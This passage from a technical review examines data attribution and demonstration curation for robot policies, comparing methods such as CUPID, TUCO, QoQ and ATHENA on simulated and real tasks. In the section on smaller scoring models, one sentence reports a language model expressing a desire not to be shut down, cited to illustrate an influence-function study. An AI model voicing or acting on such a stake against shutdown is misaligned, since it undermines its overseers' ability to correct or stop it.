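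The training set may also lack demonstrations of how to recover. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, inspected failed runs of trained policies that started in scenes from the training set. It found small deviations followed by unsuccessful attempts to recover.

In large pooled collections, the gap can lie between data sets from different laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The two tasks come from different data sets. Xing and colleagues attribute such failures to the structure of the collection, in which each laboratory records a few tasks from a few camera positions, with very little overlap between laboratories. The scene's appearance therefore indicates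 which data set a recording belongs to and which tasks are likely, so a policy can do well in training while mostly ignoring the instruction.

They quantify this for two equally large data sets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each one, viewpoint and task are independent. A normalised measure of how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, is then

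4 / (4 + D)

D is the total diversity of tasks and viewpoints within the two data sets, calculated by adding the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints in each, in bits. If each data set has a single task and a single viewpoint, D is 0 and the task can be predicted perfectly from the viewpoint. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so D is 8 bits and the measure falls to a third. The measure falls further if the data sets share some tasks or viewpoints.

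None of the more than one million recordings in Open X-Embodiment creates this correlation on its own. An investigator who scored whole data sets instead might well find that the one with the Coke task is responsible for the robot reaching for the can. Removing that data set could stop the mistake, but it wouldn't add recordings of the spoon task from new viewpoints. Xing and colleagues recommend recording tasks from more varied viewpoints and making the data sets overlap, or modifying existing images to imitate this variety when new recordings are too expensive.

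### Causes outside the data

Attribution methods hold the training procedure fixed and vary the data, so they can't identify a training choice as the cause of a failure. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must complete five tasks in a row, provides a clear example. Its demonstrations already include cases where the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. Chen, Hou and colleagues changed training so that two such demonstrations always contributed to the same update. Without any new data, the robot completed all five tasks in 76% of runs, up from 58%, though they used only one training seed for each procedure.

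Scores computed for the original policy would have ranked the demonstrations without showing that the same demonstrations could produce a much better policy. The influence function is particularly unsuited to showing this because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, and the location of that minimum doesn't depend on which examples were used in the same update.

No robot study seems to have examined attribution scores for failures caused by sensor or hardware faults. In simple cases, the leave-one-out definition correctly attributes such a failure to none of the demonstrations. If a broken motor prevents the gripper from closing, the robot will fail with or without any given demonstration, so every leave-one-out effect on the success rate is zero. But CUPID's estimated scores won't all be zero, and the worst-ranked demonstrations might be good examples of the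 approach. Deleting them wouldn't fix the failure and could make the policy worse.

Retraining without the blamed demonstrations would reveal this mistake, because the robot would still fail. But a successful retraining test doesn't rule out a cause outside the data. In TuckBox, the robot had failed in testing because someone shifted the weight in the bin, yet changing the training data restored success. Attribution identifies data that would have prepared the policy better for the altered bin. Moving the weight back would presumably have fixed the failure too, without retraining.

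## Does removing the blamed demonstrations make the robot better?

In TuckBox and Bookshelf, Agia and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into the data, and removing the demonstrations responsible corrected the robot's behavior. Most data sets have no planted flaw, only a mixture of better and worse demonstrations. Removing the lowest-scoring ones from such a data set can raise the success rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the task and how many are removed.

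### Filtering and selection

Engineers can use attribution scores to filter a training set by removing the k lowest-scoring demonstrations. They can also use the scores to select new data by adding the k highest-scoring demonstrations from a separate pool. CUPID does both, and it avoids searching through combinations of demonstrations by assuming that their individual effects add up.

The shortcut ignores interactions between recordings. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup that can stand on the left, in the middle or on the right. Two nearly identical recordings show the left position and score 6 each, and one recording shows the right position and scores 5. Once the training set includes one left-hand recording, the other would probably help less than the right-hand one, but its score stays at 6, so choosing the top two selects both left-hand recordings.

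Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *TUCO* by keeping the influence on each rollout separate. If the robot succeeded once in each position, the two left-hand recordings might each have influences of (6, 0, 0) on the three rollouts, and the right-hand one (0, 0, 5). CUPID uses only the totals. TUCO also uses what remains after subtracting the part of each recording's influences that lies along the returns. Because the returns are equal here, this means subtracting the average. Both left-hand recordings leave (4, −2, −2), so once one is selected, the other adds nothing new, while the right-hand recording leaves a different pattern and would still add something. TUCO picks demonstrations one at a time by a weighted sum of usefulness and novelty. Novelty has a weight of only 0.2, so it mainly decides between demonstrations with similar usefulness scores. In simulated tests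 of policies trained on data from two simulators, this method raised success by an average of 2.1 percentage points over ranking by CUPID's score alone, and by 3.0 points when the selection was a quarter of the pool or less.

Deciding how many demonstrations to remove is a separate problem, as TuckBox showed. Engineers could remove every demonstration with a negative influence if the demonstrations' effects added up and the scores had a reliable zero point, but the substitutes that CUPID needs for diffusion policies don't provide that zero point.

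The best number of demonstrations to keep varies a lot between tasks. When Zhu and colleagues ranked simulated demonstrations by CUPID's score, success on the Peg task rose from 54% with the top 5% of the pool to 71% with the top half, then fell to 67% with the top three quarters. On CupCake, success stayed between 47% and 54% over the whole range, a spread not much larger than the variation between training seeds.

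### CUPID on RoboMimic and a rope

RoboMimic is a simulated benchmark with 300 successful, quality-labelled demonstrations per task from operators of varying skill. Agia and colleagues used three of its tasks: Lift (easy), Square (precise insertion) and Transport (two arms). In the filtering experiments, they scored a random two thirds of the demonstrations using 100 rollouts, removed different amounts and trained new diffusion policies with three seeds.

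On Lift, the policy trained on all the data already succeeded every time, so curation could not improve it, but about 15% of the data was enough to match it. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations lowered the success rate. Filtering clearly helped only on Transport. The best policy there was trained on demonstrations selected by a version of CUPID that adds a quality score. It succeeded more often than the official diffusion policy, with fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations and less than a tenth of the parameters. Agia and colleagues suggest that bad demonstrations do the most damage in complex tasks that require precision.

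They also say that all the Square demonstrations appear important, but later work suggests that many can be removed if the right ones remain. Zhu and colleagues used TUCO to remove half of a Square training set and got a better policy than with all of it. Their policy also succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than one trained on the half CUPID kept. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, kept only the 50 smoothest of the 300 Square demonstrations and reached 75%, compared with 76% for the full set. The policies differed between these experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

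Agia and colleagues tested filtering and selection on a real robot with Figure-8, a task in which an arm ties a simplified sailor's knot around a cleat. The 160 demonstrations included 40 from each of four quality tiers. The operator worked steadily and without errors in the best tier, but at a varying pace and with some retries in the lower ones. Curation with CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection, and adding the quality score improved it further.

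They then tested whether a small policy could choose data for a much larger one. This would save computation, since calculating influences over a full data set takes about as much computation as training. They fine-tuned π0 on the Figure-8 and TuckBox demonstrations that CUPID had chosen using small diffusion policies, and it succeeded considerably more often than when fine-tuned on the uncurated data. Pretraining on a large and varied collection evidently hadn't taught π0 to ignore clumsy or unreliable demonstrations.

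The transfer was incomplete, though. π0 did better than the diffusion policy on uncurated data but only as well or slightly worse on curated data. Agia and colleagues argue that removing poor behaviour should help any policy, since trying to slide a bin that no longer slides reliably will fail whichever network controls the arm. That argument is convincing for TuckBox but less so for subtler differences between demonstrations, which can matter to one type of policy and not to another. Xu and colleagues avoid the question by computing influences for π0 itself.

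### When better demonstrations don't make a better policy

A simpler approach would be to remove the demonstrations that people consider bad. Agia and colleagues tested this by filtering the RoboMimic data using its quality labels. The average quality of the remaining demonstrations necessarily rose steadily, but the success rate fell on two of the three tasks.

Part of the explanation is that every removal leaves less data. A clumsy demonstration may be the only one that starts from a certain position or shows how to recover from a slip. When the number of demonstrations is fixed, quality labels predict success better. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, added 45 RoboMimic demonstrations per task to a small set of target demonstrations. Policies averaged 40.9% success with 45 chosen at random, 30% of which had the top quality label. They averaged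 58.2% with a selection in which 76% had that label, but a third selection with 63% did almost as well, at 57.3%.

DemInf, a method from 2025, estimates quality without people or rollouts. It uses the mutual information between states and actions, which is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they remain once the state is known. Demonstrations score well if their actions vary widely overall but are consistently similar in similar states. In Agia and colleagues' filtering tests on RoboMimic, DemInf kept demonstrations with better quality labels than any other method without access to those labels did. Policies trained on the demonstrations selected by CUPID still matched or beat those trained on DemInf's selection.

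On RoboMimic, averaging CUPID's performance score with Agia and colleagues' own quality score gave the highest success rates and beat filtering or selecting by the quality labels in three of five settings.

In TuckBox and Bookshelf, adding the quality score made CUPID's selection worse, because the more predictable demonstrations showed the strategy that failed. DemInf had the same problem. Watching the failed rollouts could help an engineer decide whether to use a quality score. Favouring clean demonstrations will probably help if the robot has the right plan but fumbles it, but a quality score is likely to keep the wrong data if the robot carries out the wrong plan cleanly, as in TuckBox.

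### Smooth demonstrations

Smoothness is another sign of quality, and it takes even less computation to measure, at under a second per demonstration. Kulkarni and colleagues use two measures, based on research showing that skilled human movement is smooth. Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and penalises demonstrations with a lot of rapid variation. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) fits smooth curves to the motion between gripper openings and closings and measures how far the recording deviates from them.

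Their results are good for such a simple method. On Transport, training on the 50 demonstrations with the best SAL scores gave a 55% success rate, compared with 39% for all 300. When a real arm pushed a block, training on 100 demonstrations selected from 200 using TED gave 88%, compared with 68% for the full set and an average of 59% for three random halves. In a pick-and-place task with 80 demonstrations, the smoother half did as well as the full set, at 76%, while random halves averaged 55%. Any attribution method that needs gradients and rollouts should have to beat this simple baseline, but few attribution studies include the comparison.

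It's less clear that these scores detect smoothness. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) compared demonstrations by better and worse operators on a RoboMimic task of moving a can. Given a random demonstration from each group, SAL ranked the better operator's higher 95% of the time. Ranking by duration alone was right 96% of the time, because the worse operators took about twice as long. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL was right only 63% of the time, although that group contained only seven demonstrations by worse operators. The same pattern appeared on the Square task. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test whether keeping the shortest demonstrations would have worked just as well.

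Bassi also tried the measures on data that included failures. This data consisted of 3,900 machine-generated attempts of equal length, of which 18% succeeded. The table gives the average success rates of policies trained on different parts of it. The behaviour-cloning policy predicts an action directly, unlike the diffusion policy. Jerk, the average rate at which acceleration changes, is the older measure that SAL and TED were meant to improve on.

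| Training data | Behaviour cloning | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| random half | 36% | 12% |
| half with the best TED scores | 24% | 9% |
| half with the lowest jerk | 33% | 21% |
| successful attempts only | 89% | 54% |

TED made the behaviour-cloning policy clearly worse than random choice did. In the recordings Bassi inspected, successful attempts strayed from the smooth curve because they included a large, committed movement to grasp the can, while failed attempts mostly hovered in place, which a smooth curve fits well. This isn't quite a fair test of Kulkarni and colleagues' method, since they assume someone has already removed the failures, and Bassi had to reimplement TED from their description. But it shows that a score that separates skilled from unskilled operators can be useless for separating successes from failures.

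In the jerk experiment, the same half of the data nearly doubled the diffusion policy's success rate but gave the behaviour-cloning policy no detectable benefit. Bassi notes that the way the policies represented actions may partly explain this. Either way, the result matters for attribution too, because whether a demonstration is worth keeping depends partly on the policy that will learn from it. That is a reason to be careful about reusing one policy's curated data for another.

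### Scoring against a few trusted demonstrations

Quality over Quantity (QoQ), the gradient-similarity method from Lee and colleagues, needs only 10 to 20 trusted demonstrations of the desired behaviour and no rollouts. It scores each training step by its best match among the trusted steps, averages the scores over each demonstration, and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping individual high-scoring steps, but this selected too many grasping steps and too few reaching steps, and the resulting policies did worse.

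When the training data included failed recordings, QoQ filtered them out well, and policies trained on its selections outperformed those trained on competing methods' selections. In simulation, a policy trained on QoQ's selection put the can in the right bin 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which looks for similar motion in the images. When a real arm grasped a banana, the success rates were 86.7% for QoQ and 56.7% for the best competitor.

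In both cases, QoQ kept as many recordings as there were successes, so Lee and colleagues used the success labels to set the cutoff. Anyone with those labels could delete the failures directly. The experiments are best read as a check that the scores recover a known answer, an ability that would be useful for data without labels. If the number of successes is unknown, Lee and colleagues keep half the data. Keeping fewer than 60 banana recordings, the number of successes, still beat using all 100. The amount kept had a noticeable effect, though, and they recommend trying several sizes.

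Another experiment used no failed demonstrations. The training data had 20 recordings each of the arm moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, and the task was to move a banana. Training on the half that QoQ selected gave a success rate of 93.3%, higher than training on all 80. This setup is closer to the problem engineers usually face, though it is a single task with few recordings.

QoQ can also use rollouts when trusted demonstrations aren't available. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the uncurated policy 20 times, and it succeeded 5 times. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures, weighted by the number of each. The retrained policy opened the cabinet more often. Subtracting similarity to failures resembles CUPID's use of a return of −1, and it carries the same risk of penalising good steps in failed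 runs.

The most realistic test used DROID, a large collection of demonstrations recorded in many places. Lee and colleagues took 200 attempts to pick up and place a pen or pencil, 67 of which had failed naturally, and scored them against 20 other successful attempts. QoQ's selection contained a larger share of successes than the selections of two similarity-based methods. This shows that QoQ can recognise natural failures in varied surroundings. However, Lee and colleagues report no success rate for a policy trained on the selection, so the test doesn't show whether removing the failures makes a robot better.

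### Attribution methods head to head

Two studies from late 2026 compare several attribution methods on the same tasks and reach rather different conclusions. Zhu and colleagues had 1,200 simulated demonstrations per task and only 10 successful runs on the real robot. They used each method to select 600 of the simulated demonstrations, then trained a policy on that selection and the 10 real runs. The table gives success rates in percent over 40 real trials per task.

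| Simulated data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,200 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| random 600 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| most similar to successful runs | 5.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| most diverse (FAKTUAL) | 10.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| DataMIL | 22.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

On Peg and CupCake, CUPID's choices were far better than random ones, which is strong evidence that its ranking was informative, even though the scoring runs were all successes and couldn't show which demonstrations lead to failure. DataMIL did well on CupCake but was barely better than using the full data on Peg. The differences between TUCO and CUPID on Peg and StackCube could be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the real-robot results vary across training seeds.

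Jeong and colleagues found much less benefit. They gave each method a few demonstrations of new tasks and a pool of recordings of other tasks, then fine-tuned two pretrained policies, Octo and SmolVLA, on what it selected. Their comparison includes their own method, PICKER, and RoboDrop, which compares gradients during a short warm-up period of training, but not CUPID. The table gives average success rates in percent on three simulated benchmarks.

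| Benchmark and policy | No added data | Random | QoQ | DataMIL | RoboDrop | PICKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100, Octo | 31.8 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | 25.2 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| LIBERO-X, Octo | 16.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 18.0 |
| LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | 15.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| RoboCasa365, Octo | 17.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

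QoQ, DataMIL and RoboDrop beat random selection in 8 of 15 comparisons, about what we'd expect by chance. On LIBERO-X with Octo, training on their selections gave worse results than adding no data.

DataMIL's poor result on LIBERO-100 is surprising because Dass and colleagues reported that it gained about ten points over training on all the data, with the same pool, target tasks and type of policy. One likely reason is that Jeong and colleagues made a single selection for all ten target tasks, which may blur scores meant for one task. They also had to adapt the competing methods to their setup. But QoQ performed about the same as random selection even when Jeong and colleagues chose data separately for each task. Its earlier successes mostly involved picking out failed recordings, whereas the LIBERO pool consists of competent demonstrations of other tasks, which are harder to tell apart by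 usefulness.

PICKER is itself close to an attribution method. If a policy's output is a linear function of an internal representation φ of the observation, the dot product of two examples' gradients splits into two factors:

gradient similarity = (φ · φ′) × (e · e′)

Here e and e′ are the policy's errors on the two examples. Training on one example helps with the other if the policy represents the situations similarly and errs in the same direction on both. PICKER computes normalised versions of both factors by running the pretrained policy, without gradients or further training. Real policies aren't linear, so this only approximates gradient similarity. Yet when Jeong and colleagues replaced the errors with the exact quantities from a backward pass, success on LIBERO-100 fell from 35.3% to 31.3%. A more faithful calculation of gradient similarity gave a worse training set, so a method's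 success at curation is weak evidence that its attributions are accurate.

In both studies, the researchers' own method performed best overall. An independent comparison that includes CUPID, DataMIL, QoQ and a simple smoothness filter would be more informative, but none seems to exist.

Jeong and colleagues also repeated the selection with different random seeds, choosing 45 demonstrations per task each time. For the three existing attribution methods, two selections shared only 40% to 55% of the demonstrations that appeared in either one, so 13 to 19 of the 45 changed with the seed. That may be acceptable for curation, since different subsets can train equally good policies. It is a bigger problem for explaining a failure, because a demonstration blamed in one run of the analysis could easily be missing from the next.

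## Can attribution be computed for robot foundation models?

A robot foundation model is a large policy, such as the VLA model π0, that developers pretrain on broad data and then fine-tune for particular tasks. Most attribution results so far come from much smaller policies. CUPID's diffusion policies had about 24 million parameters, while π0 has 3.3 billion. Xu and colleagues used ATHENA to compute CUPID-style scores for π0's fine-tuning data, 2,500 simulated demonstrations of 50 tasks. The calculation took the equivalent of about 26 hours on one graphics processor. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for a VLA model's pretraining data.

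### Projecting the two factors of a gradient

The 2,500 demonstrations contain 560,500 recorded steps, and each step needs its own gradient. A full gradient of π0 takes about 13 GB. Compressing it directly by random projection means computing the whole gradient and then multiplying it by an enormous random matrix. ATHENA avoids both operations by using the structure of a linear layer's gradient.

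A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Raising the weight that connects input j to output i changes only output i, in proportion to xⱼ. If δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to output i, the slope with respect to that weight is therefore δᵢ · xⱼ. The whole gradient is a multiplication table with the δs down the side and the inputs along the top, which mathematicians call an outer product:

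gradient = δxᵀ

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this table has 16.8 million entries, but the two lists that generate it contain only 8,192 numbers. ATHENA multiplies each list by its own random matrix, P_out or P_in. If each matrix has 64 columns, each list shrinks to 64 numbers, and their outer product is a 64 by 64 table with 4,096 entries. Nothing is lost by compressing the lists before multiplying them, because

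P_outᵀ (δxᵀ) P_in = (P_outᵀ δ)(P_inᵀ x)ᵀ

Projecting the full gradient of this layer to 4,096 entries with an unstructured random matrix would take about 69 billion multiplications, and the matrix itself would have about 69 billion entries. Projecting the two lists instead takes about 530,000 multiplications. The saving is smaller in practice because a VLA model passes many tokens through each layer at every step, and the gradient is the sum of one outer product per token. *LoRIF* gives the formula for this case, which compresses each token's lists before adding up the products. With 1,000 tokens, this would still take about 130 times fewer multiplications than projecting the full gradient.

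### A low-rank inverse Hessian

The influence function also needs the inverse of the damped matrix ΦᵀΦ + λI, where Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training steps. ATHENA uses a randomised algorithm to find the r directions that account for most of these gradients, with r much smaller than the number of entries in each gradient. Let σₖ² be the curvature along direction k, and let aₖ and bₖ be the components of the rollout step's gradient and the training step's gradient in that direction. Apart from its sign, the influence is then approximately

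Σ (over the r directions) aₖ · bₖ / (σₖ² + λ)

This replaces the inversion of a large matrix with r divisions, but it ignores every other direction. With a λ of 1, the full formula would multiply aₖ · bₖ by 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 99 and by 1 in a direction with no curvature. ATHENA therefore discards the directions that the full formula weights most. *LoRIF* uses a similar decomposition but keeps the remaining directions, with a weight of 1/λ. The difference could matter for an unusual demonstration, whose gradient may lie mostly in directions that few others share. But those directions may be mostly noise, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the shortcut changes the ranking.

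The table gives the cost of each step in GPU-hours for all 50 tasks.

| Step | Without acceleration | ATHENA |
|---|---|---|
| computing and compressing gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| inverse Hessian | 50.0 | 2.5 |
| total | 8,054.6 | 25.7 |

ATHENA's 313-fold speedup is relative to Xu and colleagues' own unaccelerated version, which ran out of memory unless it processed one step at a time. The factored projection from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) accounts for almost all of the saving. With that projection and the ordinary inverse, the calculation would take about 73 GPU-hours, so the low-rank inverse makes it roughly three times faster.

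Even the 50 hours for the ordinary inverse are hard to explain. Xu and colleagues give the compressed gradients 4,096 entries. Forming a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from 560,500 gradients and inverting it takes about 10 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Either most of the time went on something else, such as reading data, or the matrix was larger. A low-rank inverse is more useful for larger projections, because the memory for an ordinary inverse grows with the square of the projection's size. In *LoRIF*'s tests on a small language model, attribution with larger projections predicted the results of retraining better.

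None of these figures include rollouts. Xu and colleagues list the cost of running a physical robot on every task as a limitation, and faster gradient calculations don't reduce that cost.

### Comparing demonstrations of different tasks

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of π0 on all the tasks together, so they had to decide how many demonstrations of each task to keep. Raw influence scores are a poor guide because tasks differ in length, kind of motion and how strongly they affect one another. Suppose two tasks have 120 demonstrations each, with scores spread evenly from −10 to 10 for the first and from −1 to 1 for the second. Keeping the best two thirds overall would keep about 64 from the first task and 96 from the second, even though the tasks differ only in the scale of their scores.

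The effect was much larger in an experiment with six real-robot tasks and 120 demonstrations per task. Xu and colleagues wanted to keep 480 of the 720 demonstrations. A single ranking by raw score kept 115 demonstrations of picking up fruit, 113 of retrieving items from a shelf, and only 13 of Stack Bowls. Nothing suggests that the other 107 Stack Bowls demonstrations were all harmful.

ATHENA corrects for this by using ranks. It computes each demonstration's influence on rollouts of its own task and, separately, on rollouts of all the other tasks. It converts both to ranks, rescales them so that better ranks are closer to 1, and multiplies them. For example, a demonstration that ranks 12th out of 120 for its own task gets 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, and if it gets 0.5 for the other tasks, its final score is 0.45. Own-task ranks have the same spread in every task, so a task can't dominate the selection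 just because its raw scores are larger. With this correction, the selection was balanced across the six tasks.

However, ranks discard the size and sign of an effect. If every demonstration of a task is helpful, some still rank last, and ATHENA may remove them while keeping harmful demonstrations of another task. The final score also no longer estimates a change in the success rate. That may be acceptable for curation, but someone investigating a failure on one task should look at the raw influence on that task's rollouts.

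### Results in simulation and on a real robot

RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Its "clean" tests use scenes like those in the demonstrations, while its "randomised" tests vary the scenes much more and are meant to be harder. Xu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked demonstrations, fine-tuned π0 on the rest and tested it on all 50 tasks. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on the same selections, without computing new scores for it. In the table, ρ is the share of demonstrations removed, and the success rates are averages in percent.

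| Share removed (ρ) | π0, clean | π0, randomised | π0.5, clean | π0.5, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.4 | 15.4 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| 10% | 44.7 | 17.7 | 67.3 | 37.8 |
| 25% | 42.0 | 14.8 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 17.3 | 63.3 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 35.4 | 12.4 | 53.9 | 26.7 |
| 90% | 23.9 | 9.7 | 37.9 | 16.8 |

π0 did about as well with half of the demonstrations as with all of them. But removing 25% gave worse results than removing either 10% or 50%, which is odd if the ranking is good. The selections come from one ranking, so the policy trained on 75% of the data had all the demonstrations in the 50% selection plus the next-best quarter. π0.5 shows no such dip on the same selections, so the cause was probably chance in π0's training or testing. If chance can produce a dip of that size, it could also account for π0's gains of one or two points.

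Curation helped more when there was more data to spare. Xu and colleagues built a pool of 1,650 demonstrations of three tasks, recorded in both clean and randomised scenes. Removing half of it raised π0's success from 36.3% to 48.3% in clean tests and from 37.0% to 42.3% in randomised ones. With a pool of only 150 clean demonstrations, curation made little difference. When they trained on only 5 or 10 of the 50 tasks, removing half of the data made the policy worse.

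On the real robot, Xu and colleagues ran 25 trials of each of the six tasks.

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| all data, a separate policy for each task | 46.7% |
| all data, one policy | 60.0% |
| random two thirds, one policy | 50.0% |
| shortest two thirds, one policy | 47.3% |
| ATHENA's two thirds, one policy | 68.0% |

ATHENA's policy succeeded in 102 of 150 trials, compared with 90 for the policy trained on all the data and 75 for the one trained on a random selection. The random selection is the better comparison for testing the ranking, because both policies had the same amount of data. Keeping the shortest demonstrations worked no better than choosing at random. Short duration had been a good sign of a skilled operator on RoboMimic, but Xu and colleagues describe all 720 demonstrations used here as high quality, so differences in length may have had little to do with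 skill.

The gains for π0.5 in simulation look much larger than those for π0, but some of the results with the full data are strange. The π0.5 policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded at Click Bell in 6% of clean tests and 85% of the supposedly harder randomised ones. At Click Alarmclock, the figures were 22% and 62%. In clean tests, the policy also succeeded only 3% of the time at hitting a block with a hammer and 14% at opening a laptop, while the older π0 achieved 60% and 49%. A fault in training or testing seems a more likely cause than a few bad demonstrations, particularly for Click Bell, where the policy could evidently do the task.

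When Xu and colleagues removed 10% of the data, π0.5 gained a total of 515 percentage points across the 50 tasks in clean tests, and these four tasks account for 318 of them. The other 46 gained about 4 points on average, compared with about 10 across all 50. The randomised results are more convincing because the same four tasks account for at most a fifth of the gain there. So it's reasonable to think a selection made for π0 can help π0.5, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

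### Scoring data with a smaller model

Another way to save computation is to score the data with a small model, as Agia and colleagues did when they used small diffusion policies to choose data for π0. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested when this works. They trained language models of several sizes on ten data sets and checked whether the data that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a large one. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million closely, although the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. The agreement held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. For models trained with 370 times less computation, it did not hold on two of the six tests.

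Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to compute attribution scores for a large one. They measured how well the scores predicted the large model's results after retraining on random subsets of the data. With classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller, the rank correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. But even 0.21 is low, so a small model's scores can be almost as good as the large model's and still not be very accurate.

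A small robot policy may also fail every rollout, which leaves CUPID with no successes to compare with the failures. Language models don't have this problem, because their loss still varies with the training data even when they can't do a task. DataMIL also avoids the problem by using held-out loss, though that loss may not track success.

A small model may also be better for selecting data than for explaining a larger model's behaviour. In 2023, Anthropic applied influence functions to language models of four sizes. For one response, in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down, the most influential texts for the 810-million-parameter model only shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". In larger models, the connections between influential texts and responses were more abstract. If robot policies change with size in a similar way, attribution using a small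 policy might trace a large policy's failure to demonstrations that look similar to it, when the failure depended on something else.

### Tracing language models to their pretraining data

ATHENA covers only fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues warn that its scores may not carry over to pretraining. Work on language models gives some idea of what is feasible. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. They scored all 365 million passages as possible influences on the model's factual answers, without needing to narrow down the passages first. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the data.

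Storage needn't be an obstacle either. An uncompressed gradient for a language model with 32 billion parameters takes up 62.4 GB. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reduced this to about 116 KB by projecting the gradient onto the most informative directions and storing little more than the sign of each component. Processing each example took about a quarter of a second. The paper tested this on fine-tuning data, but the storage per example would be the same for pretraining data.

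ATHENA used 25.7 GPU-hours for 9.34 hours of recordings. At that rate, a rough estimate for the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data used to pretrain π0 is 27,500 GPU-hours, assuming a similar number of recorded steps per second. This is expensive but within reach of a well-funded laboratory. For comparison, *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix kinds of text for pretraining, reports about 34,000 GPU-hours of experiments.

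It's less clear that the scores would be good enough. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four attribution methods on a small fine-tuned language model. Scores from the method that Chang and colleagues used on pretraining data had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the results of retraining, while scores from metagradients reached 0.98. But metagradients must follow the whole training run, which is far more demanding for pretraining than for fine-tuning.

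Large data sets also contain a lot of repetition, which can make attribution harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts so they knew which documents each answer came from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, it found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced its success to almost zero. Robot data would probably cause the same problems, since they contain many similar grasps and many scenes that look alike but call for different actions.

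Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to averaging over whole documents when only a few words stated the fact. The usual loss also has almost no gradient for words the model already predicts confidently, even if the model learned the fact from those words. Changing the loss and scoring each document by its most influential words improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss requires token probabilities, which π0 doesn't produce.

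*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing selected tokens, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The scores came from a 160-million-parameter model, and the same selection worked for a billion-parameter one. Scoring short segments of robot recordings might help similarly, although DataMIL's scores for Open X-Embodiment were more reliable for whole recordings.

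Attribution to large groups of data takes less compute than attribution to individual demonstrations. *LinMix* trained 1,024 small language models, at about 0.2 GPU-hours each, to estimate the effects of 24 domains of text. A robotics laboratory could do the same with the data sets in Open X-Embodiment by training many small policies on different mixtures. Running ten rollouts of each of 1,024 policies would take an arm like Cowling's about six days. The results might show that one laboratory's recordings encourage a certain mistake, but not which of those recordings do so.

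### What robot pretraining adds

The standard influence function has a more basic problem with pretraining data. It assumes that fine-tuning reached a minimum of the fine-tuning loss. If that loss has only one minimum, the model ends up there wherever it started, so pretraining has no effect. In practice, pretraining matters because fine-tuning stops early or because a large network has many minima.

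Suppose pretraining leaves the toy policy with a reach of 2, and engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations that all reach 1. Each update moves it halfway to 1. After two updates it reaches 1.25 and hits the obstacle at 1.1, and after four it reaches 1.06 and succeeds. If the engineers stop after two updates, every fine-tuning demonstration has moved the policy in the right direction, and the failure comes from pretraining, which no ranking of the fine-tuning demonstrations would reveal.

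Engineers could score a pretraining recording as a possible addition to the fine-tuning data. Like DataMIL's scores for Octo, that score would estimate only the effect of training on the recording again. To estimate the effect of leaving it out of pretraining, engineers would have to trace its influence through both pretraining and fine-tuning.

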